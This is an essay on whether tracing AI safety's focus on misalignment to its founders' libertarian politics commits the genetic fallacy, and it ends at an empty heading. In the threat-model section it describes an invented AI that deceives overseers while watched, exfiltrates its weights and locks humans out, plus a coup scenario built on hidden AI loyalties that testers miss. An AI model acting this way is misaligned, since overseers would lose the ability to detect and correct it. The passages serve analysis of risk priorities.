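# The genetic fallacy objection to political explanations of AI risk priorities

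## The dispute over the founders' politics

AI safety researchers try to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. The field's best-known early writers gave priority to the danger that an AI system more capable than people might pursue its own aims against its builders' wishes. They wrote much less about the danger that the builders, or a government, might use such a system to rule everyone else. Some critics attribute these priorities to the politics of the field's founders, many of whom came out of the libertarian and transhumanist circles of the 1990s. Defenders reply that this argument commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of using a claim's origin to decide whether it is true.

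In its strongest form, the critics' argument is that people who distrust governments, trust technology and think about minds more readily than about institutions will notice a rebellious machine before they notice an ambitious chief executive. The critics say that the founders were such people and that their successors inherited the agenda they set. On this account, the field put rebellious machines first for reasons that had little to do with how the two dangers compare. Defenders reply that even if all of this is true, a machine trying to disempower humanity would be just as dangerous if a socialist had thought of it first, so the history does not settle whether the field chose well.

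These two claims are compatible, because the critics are talking about causes and the defenders about relevance. The two sides conflict only when a critic also concludes that the field chose wrongly, or a defender also concludes that the history has no value.

The Substack essay *Against TESCREALISM* explicitly accuses Gebru and Torres of the genetic fallacy for tracing the drive to build human-level AI back to twentieth-century eugenics. It says that John Rawls supported eugenics and asks whether that should discredit every idea that descends from him. This is a fair objection to guilt by ancestry. It does not apply to a critic who holds that the founders' politics influenced what they paid attention to, because that critic has proposed a mechanism that evidence could support or refute.

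Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, concedes more to the critics. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, yet both assume that the future will get very strange very quickly and that AI will do much to shape it. Knowing the lineage helps an outsider see those shared assumptions. But Brennan argues that the real disagreement is factual. Anyone who thinks AI might drive humanity extinct in thirty years will worry about AI, and their philosophy has little to do with it. This argument seems a little hasty, since politics can also affect which facts people look for.

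### Two threat models

A threat model describes what could go wrong with AI, how, and through whose action. In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Shah splits it into a development model of how people come to build powerful AI and a risk model of how that AI then leads to catastrophe. The two threat models in this dispute can have the same development model, but they differ in who does the harm.

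Misalignment means an AI system pursuing aims its makers or users did not intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) narrows this to a system that knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. In an invented example, a company trains a system to run research projects for months at a time, and the training leaves it with a long-term goal that nobody chose. A shutdown would defeat that goal, so the system behaves well while people are watching. It gives its overseers confident answers that it knows are wrong but that pass their checks. It recruits an outsider to help copy its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, onto servers the company does not control. Once enough copies are at work in the economy, it locks out the people who could stop it. The false answers and the recruited outsider come from Shah and colleagues.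 *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, published by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argues more generally that people will build systems with long-term goals, that those goals will give the systems reason to seek power over humanity, and that the systems might succeed.

Power concentration means a small group using AI to gain lasting control over everyone else. Even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, and some of them may refuse an order. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains that AI systems could take over those jobs and be loyal to one person. A forum post introducing the report ends with a story set in 2030. The US government gathers its most advanced AI work into a single project under Dr Nathan Reeves. Reeves replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, then orders them to plant a hidden loyalty to him in every later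 generation. Outside testers miss it because no rival's AI is good enough to find it. The military adopts many drones and tanks that run on the new systems. When the President tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves sends robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

No machine disobeys Reeves in that story, because the systems are aligned to him. This is why Forethought argues that the danger exists whether or not alignment research succeeds. Success would let a leader align AI to himself, and an unnoticed failure could give him AI systems that seem willing to help but later turn on him. Some precautions, such as audits for hidden loyalties and tight security around training, help against both dangers. But a field that worked only on making AI follow its developer's intent would not have stopped Reeves.

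The standard vocabulary also fits the Reeves case poorly. Shah and colleagues sort risks partly by which actor has bad intent, the user in misuse and the AI in misalignment, and they measure both against what the developer wanted. A project leader who plants a secret loyalty is more or less the developer, so the case fits neither category well. It doesn't fit their category of structural risks either, which covers harms that a change in one person's behaviour would not have prevented. They state that their categories are not exhaustive, and they set structural risks aside because such risks often call for new norms or institutions, which a single developer can't easily supply. The gap is therefore poor evidence of anyone's politics, but it does mean that a researcher can follow the categories carefully and never consider the possibility of a coup.

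The political explanation has something to explain, since AI safety today seems to give far more resources to alignment than to preventing concentration of power. AlgorithmWatch, a civil society group critical of the focus on superintelligence, reported in a 2025 position paper that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to safety research focused on alignment. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* counts "a few dozen" people working to reduce AI-enabled power concentration, fewer of them full time. As a rough comparison, three dozen people at $250,000 each would cost $9 million a year. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, add that the field often treats research on private concentration of power as marginal or as not safety research at all. They think this matters because a field's boundaries affect what its members read, whom they work with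 and whom governments consult. This evidence doesn't show what the founders thought twenty years earlier, or why.

### The founders and the extropians

The founders here are the writers and organisers who shaped thinking about AI risk from about 1996 to 2014, chiefly Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and their circles. Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 and later started the online "rationalist" community. Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, whose politics were broader than the extropians', and set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought AI risk to a wide audience.

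Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to change human nature radically. It has no fixed politics, and *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, an essay on transhumanist visions of the future, covers libertarian, liberal and conservative versions. Extropianism was the libertarian one. Max More first published the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, and Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy* dates the Extropy Institute to 1990 and its mailing list to 1991. In *The Extropian Principles*, a creed he posted to that list, More (1996) praised free markets as the model of "spontaneous order", placed democracy beside feudalism among the systems humanity was leaving behind, and declared extropians "skeptical of political solutions". He also wrote that technological innovation "excites rather than frightens us". An extropian named Max expressed similar views to a reporter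 for the Ottawa Citizen (1995), saying he wanted an economy that would keep reconfiguring itself, "a system without people in the middle".

Two days after More posted the principles, Ben Goertzel objected on the list that free markets drift into monopoly, and gave Microsoft's hold on software as the example. More replied on 27 July 1996 that the "domination" meant great success in the market, and denied that it harmed everyone. A critic could understandably start with this exchange, because More dismissed a concern about private power when someone raised it. But it is only one exchange, and it also shows that at least one member of the list had that concern.

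Extropianism is also a problem for the critic. More wanted power spread among autonomous agents, rejected both ruling and being ruled, and warned against central control by experts. These views seem like they should make a reader more alert to a man like Reeves, at least if Reeves works for the state. More also had no patience for predictions of doom, so extropianism does not obviously lead to a fear of rogue AI either. The critic needs a more specific account, in which the founders dropped the optimism but kept the habit of looking at machines rather than institutions. The critic also needs to date this change, because the principles themselves were revised. According to the Christian Transhumanism Wiki's *Principles of Extropy*, a later version lists "Open Society" but no longer lists "Spontaneous Order".

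### The genetic fallacy and the sociology of knowledge

The Blog of the APA's *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (2021) has a good everyday example. Researchers in Nazi Germany found that smoking harms bystanders. When Western countries considered smoking bans much later, the tobacco industry made sure people heard where the idea came from. That was a bad argument, because overwhelming independent evidence shows that smoke harms bystanders whoever noticed it first. (The founders' claims about superintelligent AI had no such body of evidence behind them, which is one reason the defenders' reply is less comfortable than the smoking case.)

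In 1926 the philosopher Mortimer Adler reviewed Will Durant's *The Story of Philosophy* for *The Nation* and accused Durant of committing "the fallacy of genetic interpretation" throughout the book, which he described as "the substitution of psychology for logic". Reference works often credit the term "genetic fallacy" to a later book, Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel's 1934 textbook *An Introduction to Logic and Scientific Method*.

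According to Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, writers first used the term "genetic fallacy" for confusing the logical structure of a scientific theory with the history of how people arrived at it. Later textbooks extended it to beliefs of every kind. Some count only attempts to discredit a belief by its origin, while others also count attempts to support one. Klement's example covers both. If a politician adopts a position on gun control because she learned from a study that she would otherwise lose the election, it does not follow that the position is wrong, nor would it follow that the position is right if adopting it lost her campaign money. But Klement also thinks the textbooks are too sweeping in rejecting such reasoning, since the way a belief came about sometimes bears on whether it is true.

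While Adler was complaining, a discipline was forming that deliberately did what he objected to. The sociology of knowledge studies how people's place in society shapes what they think, and its founding text is Karl Mannheim's *Ideology and Utopia* (1929, in English 1936). Mannheim, a Hungarian-born sociologist, held that social position affects not only people's motives but also the questions they ask and the categories they ask them in. He applied this to every party, including his own. He thought that tracing a view to a social position gave grounds for suspecting that the view was partial and for checking how far it held, but did not refute it.

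Mannheim's version of the argument suits the critics better than the cruder charge that the founders' ideas have bad origins. On his account, the founders may have reasoned well about everything they could see, and the problem would be what their social position kept them from seeing. His account also applies to the critics, who have social positions of their own.

### Three questions in one dispute

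The dispute is heated mostly because people confuse three questions: what caused the priority, whether it was correct, and what to work on now.

What caused the priority is a question for historians. To answer it, they need to know who wrote what and when, whether people with other politics reached the same ranking, and whether the founders agreed among themselves. They cannot answer it directly from facts about how AI systems behave.

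Whether the priority was correct depends on how likely each danger was, how bad it would have been, and how much early work could have done about it, given what people could have known at the time. Politics might have led the founders to the right answer by luck, and even neutral founders might have got it wrong. If someone argued carefully that misalignment was the greater danger, a critic has to answer that argument, and dismissing it because of the person's politics would be the genetic fallacy. But the defenders tend to miss that a priority can also come about because nobody compared the dangers. In that case there is no argument to answer, and the history is the only account anyone has of why one danger got the attention and the other did not.

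What people should work on now depends on the present state of AI and on what others are already doing, so someone can think the founders were right and still want different priorities. *AI-enabled coups* argues that the case for working on coups is strong even if a human takeover would be only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, because so few people work on the problem. 80,000 Hours still puts AI takeover at the top of its list and ranks power concentration among the most pressing problems. Yet it advises most people to keep power concentration in mind rather than work on it directly, partly because badly executed plans could backfire. Neither position depends on the views people posted to mailing lists in 1996.

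Anyone judging this dispute should first state the political explanation in a form that could turn out false, and decide what kind of origin would count against the priority. Debunking arguments, which attack a belief by showing that its cause is unconnected to its truth, offer one standard. If the standard isn't chosen in advance, it is too easy to pick one that gives the verdict the judge wanted. The next step is to test the causal claim against the history. If the claim fails, it gives no reason to change one's confidence in the priority. If it survives, the judge still has to work out how much that confidence should change, which may not be much. The choice of what to work on comes last, because the history is only one of the things that bear on it, and people will have to make that choice even if historians never settle the other questions.

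## Stating the explanation so that it can be tested

The claim that AI safety researchers worry about rogue machines because the field's founders were libertarians is too vague to test. If a founder also wrote about dictators, the critic can answer that he wrote more about machines. If socialists have the same priorities, the critic can answer that they picked them up from libertarians. To make the claim testable, the critic has to say what the founders' politics caused, how much difference they made, and by what mechanism.

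### What the politics might have caused

The critic might want to explain the belief that a misaligned AI could take control from humanity. Extropian politics can't be the source of that belief, which is older than extropianism. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that as machines grew more capable, "the dominance of the machine comes nearer and nearer".

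A ranking is harder to explain away, since someone can share Wiener's fear and still think dictators are the bigger danger. But people often rank dangers without writing down a comparison.

Money and staff are easier to count, but they have other causes. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) notes that OpenAI has offered grants since 2023 for technical research on aligning superhuman AI. A company that sells AI has commercial reasons to want AI that follows instructions, so those grants would probably exist whatever Yudkowsky's politics were.

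The critic might also want to explain how the field frames its subject. Harding and Kirk-Giannini start from a simple definition, on which a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce the harms that AI systems cause, and argue that the field's own way of talking conflicts with it. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) separates the concept of AI safety from particular conceptions of it, just as everyone accepts the idea of justice but people disagree about what it requires. The ideas that critics attack belong to one conception, which takes a particular view of where artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI with the full range of human abilities) fits into human history. If so, the founders' politics could have shaped that conception, and a critic could reject it without objecting to AI safety as such.

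Some people would reject the comparison between the two dangers because they regard an AI takeover as a form of power concentration, with the AI systems as the group that ends up in power. On that view, the founders worried about power concentration from the start. This view has some merit, since people might be about equally unfree under a misaligned AI and under Dr Reeves. But a critic can still ask why the founders wrote so much about one possible tyrant and so little about the other, and the question is clearer if "power concentration" refers only to groups of people.

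The best thing to explain is probably attention, meaning how much the founders wrote about each danger and how seriously they took it. Dated documents record attention, and politics could plausibly affect it. It isn't quite the same as a ranking, because someone may write more about the lesser danger if he has more to say about it, but it is about the closest thing to a ranking in the record.

### How strong a cause, and by what route

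If libertarian politics were a necessary cause of putting misalignment first, only libertarians would have done so, and one clear counterexample would refute the claim. If they were a sufficient cause, every libertarian who thought about AI would have done so. That is false, because Max More was about as libertarian as anyone on his mailing list and dismissed predictions of doom.

The remaining possibility is a contributing cause, which, like most causes in history, made the outcome more likely without guaranteeing it. But a critic who is challenged can weaken "contributed" until it means almost nothing, so the critic should say how large the effect was. A reasonable claim is that founders with the same beliefs about AI but different politics would have paid enough more attention to power concentration for an ordinary reader of their work to notice.

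The critic also needs a route. One is recruitment, since a movement that grows out of a libertarian mailing list will probably attract libertarians at first. This doesn't explain the later field very well. According to *Against TESCREALISM*, 72% of effective altruists are on the left or centre left. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its members' money and careers, and it has close ties to AI safety.)

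The founders' politics could instead have affected which questions seemed worth asking. This is Mannheim's route, and it suits the founders best.

A priority also has to spread. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, and suggests that they may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its problems. A political scientist reviewing the early papers might have asked about coups, though it is hard to know how many would have done so.

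*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed and colleagues, covers this route in more detail. They describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. To understand how it keeps itself going, they examine online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Their opening example is an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, takes a job building language models, and then spends her spare time reading safety papers posted on the same forums.

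An early priority could easily survive this process. The student could learn from career advisers which problems matter most, from forecasters how soon they will become urgent, and from a prize announcement which question someone will pay to have answered. She wouldn't need to share, or even know, the politics of whoever first drew up the reading list. But she would pick up a good priority in the same way as a bad one. Ahmed and colleagues also trace the community's ideas to effective altruism, the study of existential risk, and longtermism (the view that our effects on the far future matter enormously), without singling out libertarianism. Their work therefore helps a critic explain why a priority lasted, but the critic still needs separate evidence about how it began.

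Money is the other obvious possible influence on AI risk priorities. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, attributes the movement's agenda partly to its founders' ideology and partly to the financial interests of technology billionaires who had invested in AI and biotechnology. Some of that support came early. In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, the philosopher Émile Torres points out that the investor Peter Thiel founded the Singularity Summit, a conference on superintelligence, with Yudkowsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Rich owners of AI companies may well prefer a threat model in which they aren't the threat. But if donors' preferences shaped the agenda, the founders' own politics are secondary and the critic should study the donors.

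### The TESCREAL paper and its critics

The best-known attempt to explain the politics of AI by its intellectual ancestry is the paper on the "TESCREAL bundle" that Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru published in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarianism and cosmism are closely related to transhumanism. Singularitarians expect machines to surpass human intelligence and transform the world, and cosmists hope that people will merge with machines and spread through space.

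Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, explains that Gebru and Torres wanted to know which ideologies drive the race to build AGI. They read the writings of leading figures in that race, reporting on the projects and money that connect the organisations involved, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They found that twentieth-century eugenicists had developed transhumanism, and that the other ideologies in the bundle were closely tied to it, which gives the bundle "a common genealogy going back to first-wave eugenics". First-wave eugenics began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century and was the attempt to improve the human stock by controlling who had children.

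Gebru and Torres draw conclusions about the present from this ancestry. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from Gebru's research institute, presents racism, ableism and similar attitudes in the movement to build AGI as a result of its eugenic roots, and adds that the movement's systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power. Gebru and Torres also accuse companies of using safety language to avoid accountability. They recommend that researchers build systems with well-defined purposes instead of AGI.

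The charge of genetic fallacy is fair when applied to the inference from intellectual ancestry. *Against TESCREALISM* points out that the same inference would condemn anyone with a eugenicist great-great-grandfather. But Gebru and Torres also quote living members of the movement, and those quotations are evidence about the people quoted, whatever their intellectual ancestry. Their recommendation doesn't depend on ancestry either, because it relies on the argument that nobody can design proper tests for a system meant to do everything. That argument is equally strong or weak whoever first wanted AGI.

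Brennan objects that Torres confuses the assumptions behind a conversation with the beliefs of the people having it. In Brennan's comparison, a medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats both take elections and free speech for granted, and might miss that they disagree about nearly everything else. Many effective altruists worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism. Torres replies that the seven TESCREAL ideologies are like neighbouring places on a wall map, which look separate close up but merge from across the room. Torres dismisses the quarrels between them as "the narcissism of small differences". Torres also rejects Eli Sennesh and James Hughes's charge that TESCREAL is a conspiracy theory, and calls it a descriptive claim about where Silicon Valley's worldview came from.

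Grouping thinkers broadly may be sensible for describing Silicon Valley, but it is a serious problem for explaining why the founders worried about one danger more than another. The intellectual influences that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share can't explain why only Yudkowsky expects misaligned AI to kill everyone.

Torres also argues that a full explanation of the race to superintelligence must mention all seven ideologies. This may be true of a narrative history, since the people involved kept meeting and hiring one another, but an ideology can be part of that history without having affected the outcome.

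Researchers are still building on the lineage. *Whose Safety?* (2026) cites it to argue that the movement's vision of a liberated humanity leaves out Black and marginalised people, and that fear of an AI apocalypse has spurred believers to try to build superintelligence first. These charges are important, but they concern who benefits from AI and why companies are racing to build it.

### A reconstruction of the missing argument

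None of these authors argues that libertarian politics led the founders to put misalignment above power concentration. Torres comes close in one respect, by calling libertarian transhumanism the core of the bundle and treating everything else as growing out of extropianism. But Torres is explaining the race to build AI, and treats ideology as only part of the cause. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres wrote that Microsoft and Google are "of course driven by the profit motive".

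Gleiberman says more about the turn to safety, and her account is nearly the opposite. She agrees that the extropians were "decidedly libertarian", but argues that by the late 1990s this reputation had become a liability for transhumanists who wanted universities and governments to take them seriously. In 2002 James Hughes, who later called TESCREAL a conspiracy theory, urged them to reject their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots", accept government action and concentrate on making new technologies safe. Gleiberman thinks that talking about safety then protected the movement, because transhumanists were admitting the dangers of technologies they still wanted to build. On this account the founders moved towards safety as they moved away from libertarianism. Hughes stated his strategic motive openly, which is good evidence about him but weaker evidence about Yudkowsky, who may simply have become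 frightened.

No published source seems to make this exact claim, so what follows is a reconstruction and should not be attributed to any of the critics above.

The strongest version of the explanation starts from More's remark that extropians were "skeptical of political solutions". The obvious remedies for misalignment are technical, such as better training methods and better ways of checking a system's goals, while those for power concentration are laws, courts and divided authority. People like to write about problems they think they can solve, so someone who expects political remedies to fail will find misalignment more rewarding to write about. Trust in markets makes private power even easier to overlook. More told Goertzel that a company's dominance is only great success, and someone who believes that won't see a potential catastrophe in a company owning the best AI.

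This version also fits the awkward fact that libertarians fear the state. A libertarian could see that a government might abuse AI, but his answer would be to keep the government away from it, which leaves little to research.

### Rival explanations

Critics on the right have their own political explanation. In October 2025 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused the AI company Anthropic of running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means regulation that serves the companies it is meant to restrain. On this view, talk of AI risk helps governments gain power and established companies keep out competitors. A libertarian founder would be expected to oppose both results.

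Sacks was attacking a company founded in 2021. His charge would not fit the founders of the AI risk field, because Yudkowsky had no market position to protect in 2000. It is still a useful warning that a political story deserves little credit for merely fitting the facts, since some people see anti-government politics behind the fear of AI and others see a plot to expand government.

A more serious rival explanation is that the founders chose their priorities because of an argument. Suppose someone builds a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, and nobody knows how to control it. The owner then loses power along with everyone else, and it makes little difference whether the owner was a democracy, a dictator or a software company. People can use a superintelligence to rule others only if it obeys them. So the problem of how to control it comes before the question of who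 should control it.

Whether misalignment or power concentration is the larger risk depends heavily on how likely the builders are to be able to control the superintelligence. To illustrate with invented numbers, let *p* be the chance that they can't control it, and assume that failure means disaster. Let *q* be the chance that, if they can control it, they use it to seize lasting power. The chance of disaster is then *p* from misalignment and (1 − *p*) × *q* from power concentration. If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.5, those chances are 90% and 5%. If *p* falls to 0.1 and *q* stays the same, they are 10% and 45%. Someone who is pessimistic enough about control therefore has a reason to neglect the risk of owners seizing power that doesn't depend on libertarianism.

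However, the argument has a gap. Reeves needed only obedient systems good enough to replace soldiers and officials, and those might arrive before an uncontrollable superintelligence. The argument also gives a reason to solve control first, but not to ignore everything else until then. AlgorithmWatch quotes a warning from William MacAskill and a co-author that some solutions "need to be started well in advance". The same is surely true of new laws and institutions, and success with control would bring the danger from obedient systems closer.

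Bostrom's most famous argument doesn't settle whether to worry more about AI itself or about whoever owns it. In 2003 he argued that utilitarians should make reducing existential risk their first priority, because the future could contain an enormous number of people. But the definition of existential risk that Gleiberman quotes includes anything that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth, and a permanent dictatorship would seem to qualify.

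The political explanation and the control argument could both be true. A person who thinks that planners can't control an economy may find it easy to believe that programmers can't control a superintelligence, in which case politics would have worked by raising *p*. (This is speculation, but a historian could look for signs of it.)

There are also more mundane rival explanations. The founders may have written about machines and minds because programmers and philosophers know more about those subjects than about armies. They may also have expected to build the AI themselves, and people rarely see themselves as a threat. Gleiberman quotes material from 2002 in which the Singularity Institute asked for donations towards creating superintelligent AI.

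### Hoops and smoking guns

No experiment can show whether AI risk priorities would have been different if the mailing list had had social democrats on it in the 1990s. Political scientists often face this difficulty, and one of their methods is process tracing. They break an explanation of a single case into steps, work out what evidence each step should have left behind, and look for it.

Stephen Van Evera, in *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997), classified such tests by what passing and failing would show. Failing a "hoop" test rules a claim out, but passing gives it little support. For example, a man suspected of a murder in Leeds must have been in the city that day to be guilty, but his presence is weak evidence because several hundred thousand other people were there too. Passing a "smoking-gun" test strongly supports a claim, but failing does little to weaken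 it. If a witness saw the man standing over the body with a gun in his hand, the case against him is strong, but the lack of such a witness hardly clears him.

The political explanation fails if the founders did not hold libertarian views before they settled on misalignment, which makes their earlier politics a hoop test. A smoking gun would be an email from 2001 in which a founder considers private control of superintelligence and dismisses the danger because competition will prevent it. Much of the evidence in this dispute is too weak to be either, and Van Evera called such evidence a "straw in the wind". Yudkowsky's participation in the extropian movement is an example, since Goertzel was on its mailing list too and used it to complain about monopolies.

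Whether evidence counts as a smoking gun also depends on the rival explanations. Critics point to how little the founders wrote about the owners of AI, but the control argument would also lead them to write little about owners, so this evidence can't distinguish the two explanations. Evidence that the founders were easier on private owners than on governments could, because someone who thinks that nobody can control a superintelligence has no reason to treat companies more leniently.

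### A version that could fail

The political explanation can now be rewritten as a claim that evidence could count against:

> Between 1996 and 2014, the founders paid noticeably less attention to the concentration of power, especially in private hands, than people with the same beliefs about AI but different politics would have. They did so because they distrusted political remedies and trusted markets. Later researchers inherited this low priority through reading lists, career advice and funding, whether or not they shared the founders' politics.

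The table lists what a historian should expect to find if this explanation is true, and what to expect if the founders were simply following the control argument.

| Evidence | If politics caused the priority | If the control argument caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Libertarian views come before the focus on misalignment, and the control argument appears later as a defence of it | The control argument appears before the focus on misalignment, or along with it |
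| Change over time | Founders who give up libertarianism start writing more about power concentration | Founders who become more hopeful about control start writing more about power concentration |
| Private and state power | Founders worry less about companies than about governments | Founders treat both as equally unable to control a superintelligence |
| Other communities | Independent groups with other politics pay more attention to power concentration, even if they are just as pessimistic about control | Groups that are equally pessimistic about control reach the same priority, whatever their politics |
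| Dissent among the founders | The less libertarian founders write more about power concentration | The founders who think control is easier write more about power concentration |

The political explanation strictly requires only that the founders held their political views before they focused on misalignment. If the focus came first, their politics didn't start it, though they may have helped to sustain it. Leniency towards companies would come closest to confirming the explanation, especially if a founder gave trust in markets as the reason. In the comparison with other communities, a left-wing group that learned about AI risk from Bostrom's book isn't an independent case. If the less libertarian founders were also more optimistic about control, disagreements among the founders won't help to distinguish between the explanations.

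## Deciding whether an origin counts against a belief

Even if historians found everything that the political explanation predicts, a defender of the priorities could accept it and still ask why it should change anyone's mind about which danger deserves more attention.

### The objection at full strength

The defenders' best tool is a distinction the philosopher Hans Reichenbach drew in *Experience and Prediction* (1938). He separated the "context of discovery", meaning how someone came to think of a claim, from the "context of justification", meaning the reasons for accepting it. The chemist August Kekulé, for example, said that he thought of the ring structure of benzene while daydreaming about a snake biting its own tail. Daydreams are an unreliable guide to chemistry, but that doesn't count against the ring structure, because chemists could test it without relying on the daydream. A defender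 can likewise argue that extropianism may have given the founders their idea, but that the idea should be judged by the reasons for accepting it.

In a 1941 essay, C. S. Lewis gave the name "Bulverism" to the habit of explaining why someone holds a mistaken view without first showing that it is mistaken. Its imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver, discovers the method at the age of five, when his father makes a point about triangles and his mother answers, "you say that because you are a man". Lewis's main example is a man who has done his accounts and believes that he has a large balance at the bank. Anyone who suspects wishful thinking has to check the man's sums to find out whether he is right. The man's wishes may explain an error found that way, but they don't matter if the sums are correct.

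A critic who explains the founders' fear of AI by their politics, without first showing that the fear is misplaced, is doing what Bulver did. Lewis also warned that both sides can argue this way. A defender can just as easily attribute the critics' fear of chief executives to their socialism, and then neither side is discussing AI.

However, Lewis's example depends on there being accounts to check. Suppose the man asks a friend for a loan, citing his bank balance, and the friend can't see the accounts. The friend has only the man's word, so learning that the man always thinks he is richer than he is would take away the friend's only reason for believing the account is full, though it wouldn't show that the account is empty. Many people's beliefs about AI risk are like the friend's. Nobody has built a superintelligence that escaped human control, so parts of the case rest on judgement, and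 many people have taken the founders' judgement on trust.

Reichenbach's distinction has a similar limit. Queloz, in *How Genealogies Can Affect the Space of Reasons*, accepts that how a belief or practice formed is different from what justifies it, but points out that some facts belong to both. The fallacy is to draw conclusions from irrelevant facts about origins, and the two sides often argue about which facts are relevant.

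Two hypothetical people, Ines and Colin, both believe that misaligned AI could take control from humanity. Ines believes it because she has worked through 80,000 Hours' argument about power-seeking AI systems. She can say which step is weakest and what would change her mind. Colin joined a campus group, heard that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had thought about the problem longer than almost anyone, and took their word for it. This isn't foolish, since most people believe in continental drift in the same way.

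### When an origin is evidence

Klement describes several sound kinds of genetic reasoning. If the cat's being on the mat caused someone to believe it is there, then the belief is true. That argument is valid but not much use, since anyone who knows the cause already knows where the cat is. A more useful argument is that the belief came from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For example, someone with good eyesight who looks at a cat in daylight from a few feet away is probably right about where it is.

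It is much harder to use a belief's origin to show that the belief is false. The critic would have to show that it came from what Klement calls an "anti-reliable" process, one that produces false beliefs far more often than true ones. A teenager determined to believe the opposite of everything his parents believe might be using such a process. But most bad processes are merely unreliable. A magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is right about half the time. Someone who learns that a belief came from an eight-ball should stop relying on the toy, but has no reason to believe the opposite. A critic who proves that politics produced the founders' fear of AI has shown at most that the fear came from an unreliable process. To conclude that misalignment is not dangerous, the critic would have to show that libertarian politics usually leads people to false beliefs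 about machines.

Often nobody knows how a belief came about, and people have to guess. Klement imagines being sure, without remembering why, that the 2004 Olympics would take place in Athens. He knows that he doesn't pick up beliefs like that at random, so the best explanation is that he read it somewhere reliable, and he concludes that it is probably true. He calls this "self-referential abduction", which means inferring that a belief is true from the best explanation of why someone holds it.

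Anyone who offers the origin of a belief as evidence for it invites questions about that origin. In one of Klement's examples, a Christian says that the best explanation for the early tradition about Jesus is that the events really happened. A sceptic can reply that wishful thinking or pressure to conform explains it better. This reply is legitimate, even though it looks like the genetic fallacy, because the Christian used the belief's origin as evidence. If the sceptic is right, this argument for Christianity fails, though Christianity may still be true.

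Colin's reasoning has the same form. He argues that the founders were clever and spent years on the problem, that the best explanation of their fear is that they saw a real danger, and that the danger is therefore real. The political explanation offers a different reason for their fear. If it is the better explanation, Colin's argument fails, and he can't complain of the genetic fallacy because he brought up the founders himself. Ines never relied on what the founders believed, so the political explanation doesn't weaken her argument.

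The origin of Ines's belief may still give her reason to doubt her argument for it. Klement also imagines proving a surprising theorem and reassuring himself that he rarely makes mistakes in proofs. If someone reminds him that he finished this one under great stress, or under pressure to publish, he has reason to doubt his checking, even though the proof is as good as it was before. Ines may have learned from the founders' writings what a plausible step in an argument about AI looks like. If so, she would do well to have someone else check her argument.

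### The debunking argument, premise by premise

Philosophers have studied these arguments most closely in debates about evolution and morality. If people believe that they should favour their own children because ancestors who believed it left more descendants, it isn't obvious that the belief is justified. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, examines what such arguments assume, and Kahane treats them as instances of a form that people use about ordinary facts as well. Plunkett, Buchak and Lombrozo, in *When and why people think beliefs are “debunked” by scientific explanations*, set out the form in two premises and a conclusion, roughly as follows:

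1. The process that explains our belief in X does not track the truth about X. It would have led us to believe X whether or not X was true.
2. If we learn that we would believe X whether or not it was true, we should abandon the belief.
3. So we should abandon our belief in X.

Their example is a virus that makes people believe that sunlight is extremely dangerous. A person who learns that he has caught the virus should give up the belief if the virus is the whole explanation for it. An infected dermatologist could still have other grounds for the belief, such as the evidence in her textbooks.

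The first premise claims both that politics helped to cause the founders' priority and that the founders would have feared misalignment even if the arguments for it had been bad. Critics tend to argue only for the first claim. Historical evidence could establish that claim, but the second requires more. Unlike the virus, political bias usually leaves people able to respond to reasons. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* makes a similar point about ethics. If people sometimes hold moral beliefs because they recognised good reasons for them, an explanation that mentions only scientific causes is incomplete, just as it would be for a competent mathematician's beliefs about mathematics. Likewise, finding libertarianism among the causes of the founders' priority does not rule out good reasons as another cause.

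The second premise is too strong for most real cases. Abandoning the belief may be right in the virus case, but the political explanation claims only that politics contributed. A partial influence should take away only part of the belief's support, and working out how much requires calculating with probabilities.

If the political explanation is true, Colin's belief fits the first premise fairly well. He would believe whatever the founders believed, so if they would have feared misalignment in any case, he would have too. Ines says she would change her mind if a step in her argument failed. If that is true, her belief depends on whether her argument holds up, and the debunking argument doesn't apply to it.

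### Irrelevant influences

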